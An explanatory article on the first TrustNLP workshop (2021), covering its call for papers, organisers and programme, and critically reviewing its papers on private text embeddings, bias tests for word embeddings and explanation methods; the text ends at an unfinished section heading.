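# TrustNLP 2021: the first Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing and its papers

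## The workshop: its call for papers, programme and speakers

TrustNLP, the Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing, is an academic meeting about making language software fair, private, explainable and robust. Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that deals with human language, including translation, search, voice assistants, and software that sorts documents or extracts facts from them. The first TrustNLP took place online on 10 June 2021, with three invited speakers and eight papers in its published proceedings, and the workshop has met every year since. In *From Interpretability to Control*, a retrospective on six editions, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) counted 144 printed papers, 41 of them from 2026. Four of the 2021 organisers co-wrote the retrospective.

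### The host conference

In natural language processing, a workshop is a small meeting on one subject that runs alongside a large conference. It has its own organisers, call for papers and reviewers, and usually its own proceedings. TrustNLP ran alongside NAACL, the conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional society.

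Workshop organisers had to compete for a place. In ACL's *First Joint Call for Workshop Proposals* (2020), the chairs of four conferences asked for proposals of at most four pages by 6 October 2020. They promised to judge proposals on originality, impact and the quality of the team, and to poll past conference attendees about which workshops they would go to. Successful teams then handled nearly everything themselves, including publicity, reviewing and the proceedings. The only financial support offered was one free registration for an invited speaker.

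NAACL's organisers planned to meet in Mexico City from 6 to 11 June 2021, but warned in NAACL's *First Call for Papers* (2020) that the pandemic might push the conference online. Workshop proposals also had to include a plan for virtual-only attendance. The conference moved online because of COVID-19 restrictions, as the organisers explained in NAACL's *Conference Structure* (2021). They later reported in ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021) that they had made the decision less than three months before the opening, which was around the time TrustNLP's authors were submitting their papers, or later. The conference had 2,622 registrants and 22 workshops. NAACL's board postponed its Mexico City commitment to June 2024, according to ACL's *2021Q1 Reports* (2021), and the fourth TrustNLP met there.

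### Language systems in mid-2021

In June 2021 GPT-3, OpenAI's large text generator, was a year old, and ChatGPT was 17 months away. Most NLP researchers worked on classifiers, which assign a text one of a fixed set of labels (such as favourable or unfavourable for a review), and extractors, which pull facts out of text (such as where someone was born). Gupta and colleagues describe the tasks of 2021 and 2022 as mainly classification and ranking. Researchers usually pre-trained a network on a large amount of unlabelled text, then fine-tuned it on labelled examples of a single task. Trusting such a system roughly meant being able to check why it chose a label and whether a person from another group would have got the same one.

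Most of these systems worked on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or texts so that similar meanings lie close together. Embeddings raise a fairness problem because programs learn them from large bodies of text and pick up the prejudices and other associations in that text along with the meanings. They also raise a privacy problem because an embedding of someone's private message can reveal part of what the message said.

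Differential privacy is the standard formal answer to the second. It is a guarantee that an output is almost as likely under one person's data as under another's. More exactly, take a procedure M with some randomness in it, and two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S).

With ε at 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most about 1.1, so someone who sees the output learns very little about whether any one person's record was in the data. Procedures usually get this property by adding random noise, and a smaller ε requires more noise.

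A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision, produced by a separate method after training. A typical one scores each word of a film review by how much it pushed the classifier towards "favourable". The method does not ensure that the explanation matches what the model did, and a good deal of the work on explanation in 2021 concerned this problem.

Two scores, F1 and BLEU, come up often in the papers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predictions that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found), or 2PR/(P + R). It is low when either one is low, so a system with 90% precision and 20% recall has an F1 of about 33%, compared with a plain average of 55%. BLEU, which was devised for machine translation, measures how much a generated sequence overlaps with a reference sequence by counting the short runs of words, commonly one to four long, that the two share.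 An output can resemble the reference closely enough to get a high BLEU score and still be wrong.

### The call for papers

Jwala Dhamala, one of the organisers, emailed the call for papers to several mailing lists late on 14 March 2021 (Dhamala's *CFP*, 2021). She gave 15 March as the submission date but added that the organisers had extended the deadline and that the new dates were on the website. Authors would hear back on 15 April and submit final versions by 26 April. This was close to the timetable the ACL had suggested for all NAACL workshops.

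The organisers invited work on models that are "explainable, fair, privacy-preserving, causal, and robust", a phrase they credited to the Trustworthy ML Initiative, a network of machine-learning researchers. They then listed eight topics:

- differential privacy
- fairness and bias, both evaluation and treatment
- ways of explaining and interpreting models
- accountability
- ethics
- industry applications of trustworthy NLP
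- causal inference
- generating data in a secure and trustworthy way

"Robust" is the only one of the five adjectives without an obvious partner in the list. In machine learning it means, roughly, that a system keeps working when its input changes in ways that should not matter, or when someone tampers with the input on purpose. The omission looks more like loose drafting than a decision, since the list was open ("include (but not limited to)") and four of the organisers published a paper on robustness that same year. In that paper, *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested whether methods that certify a classifier's label against word substitutions also make the classifier fairer. On several text classification tasks they did, and combining them with bias mitigation during training improved both robustness and fairness.

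Full papers could run to eight pages and short ones to four, with unlimited references and appendices. Review was double-blind, so authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. The organisers also asked each author for a statement on broader impact and ethical concerns, as the main conference did. NAACL was then trying out a more formal ethics review under Emily Bender and Karën Fort, in which a paper could be accepted on condition that its authors dealt with ethical concerns.

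Authors could choose an archival track, for papers printed in the official proceedings, or a non-archival track, for papers presented at the workshop but not printed in the proceedings. The non-archival track was open to work that was under review or already accepted elsewhere, and Dhamala told authors they could wait for their reviews before choosing it.

Researchers could also submit this kind of work to the main conference, which had areas for "Ethics, Bias, and Fairness" and for interpretability. The conference announced its decisions on 10 March, five days before TrustNLP's original deadline, and its rules allowed authors to resubmit to a later workshop. NAACL's *Workshop Deadlines* (2021) lists the same 15 March deadline for a separate workshop on privacy in NLP, then in its third edition. Researchers with privacy papers therefore had a more specialised place to send them, which is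 a reason not to read much into how few such papers TrustNLP printed.

### Why fairness and privacy together

The organisers explained the reason for the workshop in the preface to the proceedings, ACL's *TrustNLP* (2021). Accuracy had long driven progress in AI and NLP, they wrote, and the results were used in everyday products such as virtual assistants, recommendation systems and personal healthcare management. Researchers had recently begun to add fairness and privacy constraints to their models, but seldom considered the two together. The organisers thought this was a mistake because the two can conflict. Meeting a fairness objective requires knowing a user's demographic group, which is the kind of information a privacy objective is meant to withhold.

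Suppose, as an example not taken from the preface, that 1,000 people each make one request to a voice assistant and it gets 5% of the requests wrong. The error rate could be 5% for everyone, or it could be 4% for a majority of 900 and 14% for a minority of 100. A company that does not know who belongs to which group cannot tell the difference.

Differential privacy reduces this conflict but does not remove it. A trusted party could hold the group labels and publish only noisy error counts. At ε = 0.1 the textbook method adds noise that typically moves a count by about ten, which shifts the error rate by around one percentage point for the majority and ten for the minority. A ten-point shift is enough to hide the whole disparity or double it. The noise therefore distorts error rates most in small groups, where a fairness check is often most needed. A larger sample, a weaker privacy guarantee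 or volunteers willing to state their group would help, though volunteers may not resemble everyone else. The organisers' point therefore holds as a practical trade-off but not as an impossibility.

### Organisers and reviewers

Seven people organised the workshop. Four of them, Yada Pruksachatkun, Anil Ramakrishna, Satyapriya Krishna and Jwala Dhamala, worked at Alexa AI, the Amazon division behind the company's voice assistant. Kai-Wei Chang, of the University of California, Los Angeles, was an Amazon visiting academic. The other two, Tanaya Guha of the University of Warwick and Xiang Ren of the University of Southern California, were listed without an Amazon post. The workshop's topics included "Industry applications" and the preface's first example was virtual assistants, which fits the organisers' links to Amazon.

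The programme committee, which reviewed the papers, was more academic. Of its 22 members, 16 listed only a university as their affiliation, one worked at Canada's National Research Council, and five had posts at companies (two at Alexa AI, the others at Disney Research, Galois and Google DeepMind). The ACL had asked workshop organisers to arrange three reviews for each paper and assign each reviewer no more than three papers, so a committee of 22 could handle up to 22 submissions. The preface does not give the number of submissions, so the acceptance rate cannot be calculated.

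### The day's programme

The timetable in the ACL proceedings runs from 9:00 to 17:15. It starts with a short opening and the first keynote, followed by two one-hour sessions of four papers each, with a break between them. A mentorship meeting from 13:00 to 14:00 overlapped with the end of lunch. The afternoon had the second keynote, an hour of posters, the third keynote and a closing address. The keynotes took 150 minutes, compared with 120 for the paper sessions.

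The proceedings give the keynote speakers' names and posts but no titles or abstracts for their talks, and no recordings have been found. NAACL did not provide pre-recorded talks for workshop papers, though some workshops asked their own authors for them. The speakers' earlier publications and public statements suggest why the organisers might have invited them, but do not show what they said in their keynotes.

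Richard Zemel, who held an industrial research chair in machine learning at the University of Toronto, was known for work on fairness. In a TWIML interview, *Approaches to Fairness in Machine Learning with Richard Zemel* (2018), he discussed how he defined group fairness and individual fairness. Group fairness usually means comparing outcomes across groups, and individual fairness usually means treating similar people similarly. He also discussed his group's work on "learning to defer", in which a model can pass a case to another decision-maker, such as a human expert. His earlier paper *Learning Fair Representations* was about encoding people's data in a way that keeps the useful information but makes group membership hard to recover. Training such an encoder normally requires group labels, which is a concrete example of the tension the organisers raised.

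For Mandy Korpusik, the second speaker, the proceedings have only her post, assistant professor at Loyola Marymount University.

The list of speakers names the third speaker as Robert Monarch, author of *Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, but the timetable has Robert Munro. They are the same person, since the podcast Liftoff introduces Robert Munro as the author of that book. He had a doctorate from Stanford on human-in-the-loop machine learning for healthcare and disaster response. In human-in-the-loop systems, people supply or correct the examples that a model learns from. The summary of his MLOps Community talk, *MLOps Meetup #15 Scaling Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning with Robert Munro*, gives the example of self-driving cars, which can recognise pedestrians because people spent thousands of hours labelling them in videos. He had also written a workshop paper on the subject, *The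 Rapid Growth of Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2020).

### Eight papers or nine

In the preface, the organisers reported accepting 11 papers, two of them non-archival. That would leave nine for the proceedings, but the published volume, Pruksachatkun, Ramakrishna and colleagues' *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2021), contains eight.

The ACL Anthology, the open online archive of computational linguistics papers, holds eight papers from TrustNLP 2021. Its list of volumes for the conference, *2021 Annual Conference of the North American Chapter*, shows "9 papers" for the workshop, which matches the preface, but that count includes the volume's front matter. Later years confirm this. The Anthology's page for the series, *Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing (TrustNLP)*, gives counts of 9, 9, 29, 22 and 39 for 2021 to 2025.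 Subtracting one from each and adding the 41 papers of 2026 gives 144, the same total that Gupta and colleagues reached.

So one paper is unaccounted for. The page numbers run from each paper to the next without a gap, and the timetable has eight talks, so if there was a ninth paper, it had dropped out before the volume was finalised. Its authors may have moved it to the non-archival track after seeing their reviews, as the call allowed, or withdrawn it altogether. The organisers may also have miscounted. The proceedings don't indicate which explanation is more likely.

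The two non-archival papers are just as hard to identify. The organisers had offered to post a reference to each on the workshop's website if its authors wished, but by 2025 the site's front page was about the fifth edition (TrustNLP, 2025). The two papers may have been presented in the poster hour, but the 2021 timetable lists no titles for it.

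## Papers on privacy and bias: one proof and two measurement studies

Three of the eight printed papers are about privacy or bias in embeddings. One proves that a way of adding noise to embeddings protects the text they encode, and the other two measure social bias. None addresses the organisers' point that privacy and fairness can conflict.

### Adding noise to embeddings

In *Private Release of Text Embedding Vectors*, Feyisetan and Kasiviswanathan (2021), both at Amazon, wanted to let people share an embedding of a private word or message without revealing the text. They cited a 2020 study in which researchers recovered up to 68.5% of full names from embeddings trained on medical text.

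Ordinary differential privacy fits this case badly. When each person sends in their own text, the "dataset" is a single word, and the definition then requires every word in the language to produce nearly the same outputs. "Aspirin" would have to look like "Tuesday", and the embedding would be useless. The authors therefore used Lipschitz privacy (also called metric privacy), a relaxed form whose protection weakens as two inputs grow further apart. A randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-Lipschitz private if, for any two inputs x and x′ and every set S of outputs,

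P(A(x) in S) ≤ e^(ε × dist(x, x′)) × P(A(x′) in S) + δ.

Here dist is the distance between the two embeddings and δ is a small allowance for failure. If every pair of different inputs were at distance 1, this would be ordinary differential privacy for single inputs.

Feyisetan and other colleagues had published a method in 2020 that meets the definition with δ = 0, by adding random noise directly to the embedding. Its weakness is the amount of noise. The average length of the noise vector is d/ε, where d is the number of dimensions, and embeddings commonly have hundreds. The new method, PrivEmb, shrinks the embedding first:

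1. Draw a random matrix Φ with m rows and d columns, where m is smaller than d. Each entry comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/m. Everyone uses the same matrix.
2. Multiply each embedding x by Φ, which leaves m numbers instead of d.
3. Add a noise vector κ with probability density proportional to e^(−ε‖κ‖/(1 + β)), where ‖κ‖ is its length, and release Φx + κ.

The number β, between 0 and 1, is the most distortion the user will accept. Multiplying by a random matrix roughly preserves distances, and if m is large enough, the matrix is very unlikely to stretch any of them by more than a factor of 1 + β. A smaller β requires a larger m, in proportion to 1/β².

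The privacy proof bounds the ratio of the probability densities of any output w under two inputs x and x′. This ratio is e raised to the power ε(‖w − Φx′‖ − ‖w − Φx‖)/(1 + β). By the triangle inequality, the difference in brackets is at most the distance between Φx and Φx′, which is at most (1 + β) × dist(x, x′). The two factors of 1 + β cancel, so the ratio is at most e^(ε × dist(x, x′)), as the definition requires.

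For example, with ε = 10 and 300-dimensional embeddings, the earlier method adds noise with an average length of 300/10 = 30. PrivEmb's average is m(1 + β)/ε, or about 9.7 with m = 50 and β = 0.93, the values used in one of the paper's experiments.

The gain is smaller for some uses than these lengths suggest. In *𝑑X-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality*, Asghar, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) later calculated how much of the noise falls along any single direction. Their formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.73 for the earlier method in this example, and the same calculation gives 1.38 for PrivEmb. So the total length of the noise falls by two-thirds, but the noise in one direction falls by only a fifth. A linear classifier uses only an embedding's component along one direction, so it should benefit much less than a comparison of distances.

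PrivEmb also has a drawback that the earlier method lacks, a failure probability δ, which the paper sets at one in a million. It covers the chance that the matrix stretches some pair of embeddings too far. Because everyone shares the matrix, a bad draw would weaken everyone's protection at once. This seems a minor worry for single words, since an operator could check the matrix against the whole vocabulary before using it.

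The weak protection for distant pairs matters more, and in practice even near neighbours are distant. Asghar and colleagues measured an average distance of about 5.8 between a word and its nearest neighbour in one 300-dimensional set of GloVe embeddings, a widely used kind. At that distance and ε = 10, the definition allows an output to be up to e^58, or about 10^25, times as likely under one word as under its closest neighbour. Most outputs reveal far less, but the definition guarantees only this worst-case limit. The losses also add up across a message, so protecting ten words separately uses ten times the ε of one.

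### What the experiments found

Feyisetan and Kasiviswanathan compared PrivEmb with the earlier method on GloVe and fastText, two sets of 300-dimensional word embeddings. PrivEmb preserved the distances between 10,000 pairs of words better at every setting they tried. Larger values of β preserved distances better still, because they allow fewer dimensions and so less noise.

The gains were much smaller for a linear classifier trained to separate positive from negative words. With GloVe, both methods scored around 54–55% at ε = 5, 70–72% at ε = 10 and 81–82% at ε = 20, where guessing would score 50%. The single-direction calculation predicts this pattern.

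The abstract's claim of "more than 10% gains" in some cases comes from the final experiment, which used five standard text classification datasets with ε = 10 and β = 0.9. The table gives test accuracy in per cent and changes in percentage points.

| Dataset | Earlier method | PrivEmb | Change on test data | Change on training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews) | 55.61 | 58.11 | +2.50 | −0.34 |
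| CR (product reviews) | 63.97 | 71.02 | +7.05 | +4.20 |
| MPQA (opinion phrases) | 77.98 | 78.86 | +0.88 | −0.92 |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five grades) | 31.90 | 32.49 | +0.59 | +1.46 |
| TREC-6 (types of question) | 53.20 | 73.00 | +19.80 | +1.99 |

Only TREC-6 gained more than ten percentage points, though CR's relative gain was 11%. The TREC-6 result also looks fragile. Training accuracy on TREC-6 rose by only two points, to 62.5%, so PrivEmb did ten points better on unseen questions than on its training questions. The paper reports no error bars for this experiment, and a lucky test run could explain much of the gain.

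It is also hard to tell from this experiment how much the privacy protection lowers accuracy. The unprotected systems in the comparison, which scored 79–81% on MR, were different sentence encoders, not the same word embeddings without noise. Still, 58% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

### Later tests of noisy text

Asghar and colleagues examined the most common use of the earlier method, in which a program adds noise to a word's embedding and then outputs the nearest word in the vocabulary. At almost every value of ε, they got either the original word or an unrelated one, rather than the synonyms one would expect at moderate noise levels. In one example, a patient "diagnosed with depression" became one "diagnosed with evanston".

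They traced this to the nearest-word search, which returns the original word unless the noise towards some other word exceeds half the distance to that word. For the GloVe embeddings above, that threshold averages 2.9 for the nearest neighbour. Once the noise is that large, a push of only about 0.3 is enough for the second-nearest neighbour to be chosen over the nearest. Noise strong enough to replace the original word therefore tends to overshoot all its close neighbours. To counter this, they add a step that sometimes swaps the chosen word for one of its own neighbours.

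This finding does not apply directly to PrivEmb, which releases the noisy vector without searching for a word, but it does suggest an attack. Someone who receives the vector and knows the matrix can shrink the whole vocabulary in the same way and search for the nearest word. In the example at ε = 10, PrivEmb's noise in one direction is 1.38, less than half the 2.9 threshold, so the true word would usually be closer to the noisy vector than its nearest neighbour is. It would also have to be closer than every other word in the vocabulary, so the attack's success rate is an open question.

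Two later studies attacked released vectors, though neither tested PrivEmb. *ALGEN* (2025) describes attempts to rebuild sentences from embeddings protected by local differential privacy, with ε from 1 to 12. On Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share, the attack scored more than a quarter of what it scored on unprotected embeddings, and the paper treats this as a continuing risk. But on one dataset the score was about 11 to 13 at every value of ε, and the rebuilt sentences had almost no similarity in meaning to the originals. These scores seem to reflect the overlap between any two English sentences more than recovered private text.

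The other attack did much better against lighter noise. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, trained a network to remove noise from embeddings without seeing clean ones, then rebuilt the text from the result. On one embedding model this raised the BLEU score from 0.19 to 0.49, compared with 0.63 for embeddings with no noise. Their noise was not calibrated to any privacy guarantee, and it left the embeddings very close to the originals (a cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 means the same direction). The study is good evidence against relying on a little noise for privacy, but we can infer little from it about PrivEmb at the settings above.

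This kind of noise is still widely used to protect embeddings, according to *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026). The paper criticizes the noise for being equally strong in every direction, as if all parts of an embedding were equally sensitive.

### Twenty ways to run one bias test

The usual test for prejudice in embeddings was WEAT, the Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan and colleagues had introduced in 2017. It checks whether two groups of words lie closer to different sets of attribute words. One version takes male and female first names as the groups X and Y, and words about careers and families as the attribute sets A and B. Each name w gets a score:

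s(w, A, B) = mean similarity of w to the words in A − mean similarity of w to the words in B.

The effect size compares the two groups:

effect size = |mean of s over X − mean of s over Y| / standard deviation of s over all the names.

A larger value means more bias, and the value cannot exceed 2 when the groups are of equal size. To get a p-value, researchers reshuffle the names into random groups and count how often the difference is larger than in the original groups.

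Azarpanah and Farhadloo (2021), in *Measuring Biases of Word Embeddings*, asked how far the answer depends on the words "mean" and "similarity". They tried four measures of similarity:

- cosine, the usual choice, which compares directions
- Euclidean distance, measured in a straight line
- Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences in each dimension
- Mahalanobis distance, which also takes account of how the attribute words are spread out

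They combined each with five ways of summarising: the mean, the median, the minimum, the maximum, and a "minimum difference", the smallest gap between a word's distance to anything in A and its distance to anything in B. They ran all twenty versions of ten WEAT tests on six models, producing 1,200 effect sizes. GloVe and Word2Vec give each word one fixed embedding, while ELMo, BERT, GPT and GPT-2 produce embeddings that depend on the surrounding sentence.

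The table shows how many of the ten tests found a significant bias under four of the versions.

| Model | Mean cosine | Mean Euclidean | Mean Mahalanobis | Minimum difference, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 9 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Word2Vec | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| ELMo | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| BERT | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The number of biases detected in GloVe is nine, three or zero, depending on the formula. For example, all three tests of European-American against African-American names are highly significant with mean cosine, but none is significant with mean Mahalanobis. The result of zero means little, because many of the attribute sets have 25 words, which gives 625 pairs to choose from, and a word will nearly always be about equally far from the two members of some pair. The authors warned that someone could use this version of the formula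 to claim, misleadingly, that a model has no bias.

Their main conclusion, that the choice of formula changes the result, is well supported. Several of their more specific claims do not match their own tables:

- The abstract names Euclidean distance as showing the most bias, but the average effect size over all versions is higher for cosine (0.72 against 0.67), and the conclusion names cosine. Euclidean leads only narrowly in the count of significant results with the mean, by 31 to 29.
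- The text has all four context-dependent models showing fewer biases than GloVe and Word2Vec under every version. With mean Mahalanobis, GPT shows four and GloVe three.
- The text also has none of those four models linking mathematics with men and the arts with women under mean Euclidean distance. BERT does, with a significant effect size of 1.18.

The paper marks results as significant from p = 0.01 and does not mention correcting for the number of tests. If none of the biases existed, 1,200 tests would produce about 12 significant results by chance. A standard correction for ten tests per model divides the threshold by ten, which would leave six of GloVe's nine biases under mean cosine significant. The strongest findings are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference of one or two biases between models means little.

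The first WEAT test gives a further reason to doubt that the context-dependent models were less biased. It checks for a harmless association, whether flowers lie closer to pleasant words than insects do. GloVe, Word2Vec and ELMo pass easily with mean cosine, but BERT has an effect size of 0.00 and GPT-2 of 0.11. The study gave these models single words without a sentence, to keep the comparison even. If the test misses the common preference for flowers over insects in BERT and GPT-2, it may also miss prejudice in them.

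### Gender bias in nine Wikipedias

Almost all such tests had been run in English. In *Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing Across Human Languages*, Matthews, Grasso and colleagues (2021) adapted an older measure to nine languages, including the West African language Wolof. They trained Word2Vec on the June 2020 version of each language's Wikipedia.

The measure, which Bolukbasi and colleagues devised in 2016, starts from pairs such as "mother" and "father". Principal component analysis finds the main direction along which the members of the pairs differ, and the researchers treat this as the gender direction. A profession's score is the cosine between its embedding and that direction. Positive scores lean female here and negative ones male. *Gender Bias and Under-Representation in Natural Language Processing Across Human Languages* (Chen, Mahoney and colleagues, 2021), a companion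 paper by the same team, reports English scores of 0.32 for "nurse" and −0.26 for "engineer".

Matthews and colleagues had to change many of the words to make the lists work in translation. For instance, they dropped the pair "she" and "he" because the two are the same word in Farsi. They removed six of the ten original pairs, added three and cut the list of professions from 327 to 32. On English, the new lists' scores did not differ significantly from the original lists' scores, which they took as validation. But with so few words, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

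Grammatical gender was the harder problem, since many professions have a male and a female form. In German, *Wissenschaftler* (a male scientist, or a scientist in general) scored −0.06 and *Wissenschaftlerin* (a female scientist) scored 0.32. The plain average of 0.13 would suggest that science is associated with women, but *Wissenschaftler* appears 32,467 times in the German Wikipedia and *Wissenschaftlerin* only 1,354 times. Weighting the scores by those counts gives −0.04, and the team recommended doing this for every profession.

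The weighted scores followed similar patterns across most of the languages. With equal weights, the languages with gendered nouns had resembled one another but not English or Farsi. Weighting is a sensible fix, but a male score can then reflect any mix of stereotype, a shortage of articles about women, and the habit of using the male form for everyone.

To score a whole Wikipedia, the team averaged the profession scores, either counting each profession once or counting every occurrence. The table shows the results and the size of each Wikipedia, both from Chen and colleagues.

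| Language | Articles | Articles per 1,000 native speakers | Overall lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6,167,101 | 16.68 | male |
| German | 2,485,274 | 26.16 | male |
| French | 2,253,331 | 29.15 | male |
| Spanish | 1,629,888 | 3.52 | male, or slightly female when weighted |
| Chinese | 1,149,477 | 1.25 | female, but unreliable |
| Arabic | 1,067,664 | 3.44 | male |
| Farsi | 747,551 | 10.68 | male |
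| Urdu | 157,475 | 2.28 | male |
| Wolof | 1,422 | 0.26 | female, but unreliable |

These overall scores can understate bias because female and male leanings cancel out. A Wikipedia in which nurses leaned strongly female and engineers equally strongly male could score zero. The formula printed in both papers avoids this by using absolute values, but the team's overall results are signed.

The Wolof result is close to meaningless. Only two of the 32 professions appeared: the word for "person", 1,401 times, and the word for "musician", five times. Wolof's weighted score is therefore in effect the score for "person", which is not a profession. Wolof also has no standard spelling, and the software could not count terms made of several words.

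In Chinese, the pairs did not produce one clearly dominant direction, and even "father" and "son" came out as female. Chinese had over a million articles, so size was not the problem. The team had not found a set of pairs that worked. In every language except Wolof, where the word did not occur, "husband" leaned female, perhaps because people mostly write it when discussing a wife. This weakens the measure, because "wife" and "husband" was one of the pairs that defined gender. Leaving that pair out gave a clearer gender direction in every language except Wolof.

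Chen and colleagues also began collecting classic literature in English, Spanish and Chinese as an alternative to Wikipedia. The Chinese texts went back to 475 BC, and the researchers found that even the usual word for "woman" had changed over that time. A list of pairs may therefore need adapting to the period as well as the language.

Neither bias study checked whether a high score leads to unfair treatment by a system built on the embeddings. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, which appeared at the ACL's main conference two months after the workshop. They compared WEAT scores with how hundreds of trained models, in English and Spanish, behaved when detecting hate speech and working out whom a pronoun refers to. They found no correlation that held reliably across tasks and languages. A developer who lowers a WEAT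 score therefore cannot assume that the finished system is fairer, and has to test it directly.

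## Papers on explanation: four systems and one proposal for a benchmark

The other five printed papers are about explanation. Four each describe a system that explains its own output or another model's. In the fifth, Idahl and colleagues propose a way to test whether such explanations are useful.

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it matches how the model reached its decision. Suppose a classifier labels a film review favourable because the review contains the word "Friday". An explanation that points to the word "wonderful" would be plausible but not faithful. Someone looking for faults in the classifier needs the faithful explanation, which points to "Friday", even though it looks odd.

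### Rules written alongside a decision

*Interpretability Rules* (Tang and Surdeanu, 2021) is about relation extraction, the task of naming the relation, if any, between two marked items in a sentence, such as a person and a city. Older systems used hand-written patterns such as "[person] was born on [date]". These patterns are easy to inspect and usually right when they match, but they miss any sentence that words the fact differently.

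The aim was a neural network that finds more relations and still gives a rule for each. Tang and Surdeanu started from 4,697 hand-written patterns, which gave them 3,850 matching examples. They added 12,311 negative examples from other pairs of items in the same sentences. Their network has three parts:

1. An encoder turns the sentence and the two items into embeddings.
2. A classifier uses the embeddings to choose a relation, or "no relation".
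3. A decoder uses the same embeddings to write out a rule, one symbol at a time.

The encoder, classifier and decoder are trained together. The decoder's target is the hand-written rule that matched the sentence. The table shows results on TACRED, a standard relation extraction dataset.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | BLEU of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 86.9 | 23.2 | 36.6 | – |
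| Network trained on the rules' matches | 60.0 | 36.7 | 45.5 | 90.3 |
| The same without the decoder | 58.7 | 36.4 | 44.9 | – |
| Network trained on rules and labelled data | 70.2 | 64.0 | 67.0 | 92.4 |
| The same without the decoder | 71.2 | 62.3 | 66.5 | – |

The F1 gain over the hand-written rules comes entirely from recall. Four in ten of the relations the rule-trained network extracts are wrong, compared with about one in eight for the rules. Learning to write rules seems to raise the classifier's F1 by around half a point, but without error bars this could be chance.

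The BLEU score of 90.3 is less impressive than it looks because it covers only test sentences that a hand-written rule already matched, and because rules consist largely of fixed notation, which raises the overlap between any two of them. Tang and Surdeanu checked 176 decoded rules by hand and judged 33.5% correct and 31.3% approximately correct, including one with "president" where the hand-written rule had "CEO". They found that another 26.1% did not explain the prediction, and skipped the remaining 9% because the classifier had wrongly found no relation.

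Even a perfect match with the hand-written rule would not show that the generated rule caused the decision. The classifier and the decoder run in parallel, so removing the decoder after training would not change any label. The classifier might have learned to assign "date of birth" whenever a person and a date appear together, while the decoder, trained to copy what people wrote, produced "was born on". One way to find out would be to change the words in the rule and see whether the label changes, but the paper has no such test.

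Of the ten wrong labels that came with a rule, seven had a rule that was approximately right. Tang and Surdeanu took this as a sign that the rules capture the underlying meaning even when the classifier fails, but a rule that captures the right meaning can't explain why the classifier chose the wrong label.

They addressed the problem in *It Takes Two Flints to Make a Fire* (Tang and Surdeanu, 2022). One component marks the words that matter and the relation classifier uses only those, an approach they called "faithful by design". This is an improvement, though the network encodes the whole sentence before it selects any words, so the selected words' embeddings can still carry information from the rest. On 100 TACRED sentences, the marked words matched human annotations with an F1 of 62, against 36 for the best alternative. The two authors made these annotations themselves, without seeing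 the system's output.

In *Bootstrapping Neural Relation and Explanation Classifiers*, Tang and Surdeanu (2023) then turned the explanations into new rules, used the rules to label more text and retrained the classifier on that text. F1 rose from 37.8 for the starting rules to 54.0, compared with 48.6 when the classifier labelled the new text directly.

### Explanations that the model can check

A more direct approach to faithfulness is to make explanations predict something about the model, then run the model and see. Kumar, Dixit and Shah (2021), in *Interpreting Text Classifiers by Learning Context-sensitive Influence of Words*, did this with a method called MOXIE. They call the model under study the teacher and train a second network, the student, to predict how each word affects it:

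1. The teacher turns a text into an embedding z.
2. With one word hidden, the teacher produces a different embedding, z′. The difference z − z′ stands for the word's influence in that context.
3. The student receives the text with the gap and the hidden word as separate inputs, and outputs an estimate r of that difference. Training minimises the squared distance between z and z′ + r.
4. The teacher's final layer turns z′ + r into a label.

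Because the student processes words and contexts separately, it can store its results for thousands of each and combine them with little computation. The combined results can show which single-word replacements would change a label (counterfactuals), or whether one word gets worse labels than another across many contexts (biases). The student also gives the usual importance scores.

Kumar and colleagues tested MOXIE on short movie reviews, which the teacher labeled positive or negative. The student's label matched the teacher's for every word position in 89% of test reviews. The figure was 79% when using only the text with the gap, so the student had learned something about the words themselves.

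To test the counterfactuals, they ran the student's ten most confident replacements in each context through the teacher. In the median context, 90% changed the label. Without that selection, the median was 63%. One successful example replaced the last word of "it's slow – very, very slow" with "enjoyable". The student found no counterfactual in a third of the 872 reviews, and the test doesn't measure how many it missed.

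The bias test compared "straight" with "lesbian" in 29,885 contexts from positive reviews. The student predicted a positive label with "straight" and a negative one with "lesbian" in 709 contexts, and the reverse in only 18. In the 709 contexts, the teacher's labels matched 65% of the student's predictions for "straight" and 76% of those for "lesbian", so both must have matched in at least 41% of the contexts, or about 290. This is good evidence of a bias in the teacher, though other meanings of "straight" may explain some of the gap, and many of the sentences are artificial ("almost every lesbian facet of production").

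The importance scores did less well. In 49 reviews that the teacher had mislabelled, the researchers hid words in order of importance until the label changed. On this test, MOXIE's influence scores did worse than LIME, a popular method that explains one decision at a time by hiding words and fitting a simple model to the effects. A second MOXIE score, based on how many replacement words would change the label, did about as well as LIME.

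The student is itself a large neural network, and Kumar and colleagues had written that an explanation method should not create more black boxes. I think this objection matters little if people use MOXIE as a fast search, about 450 times faster than querying the teacher, and then check what it finds. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly says that explanations used for debugging must be ones that evidence could prove wrong. MOXIE's counterfactuals can be tested this way, which is often not true of a heatmap of important words.

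### An optimal grouping as its own explanation

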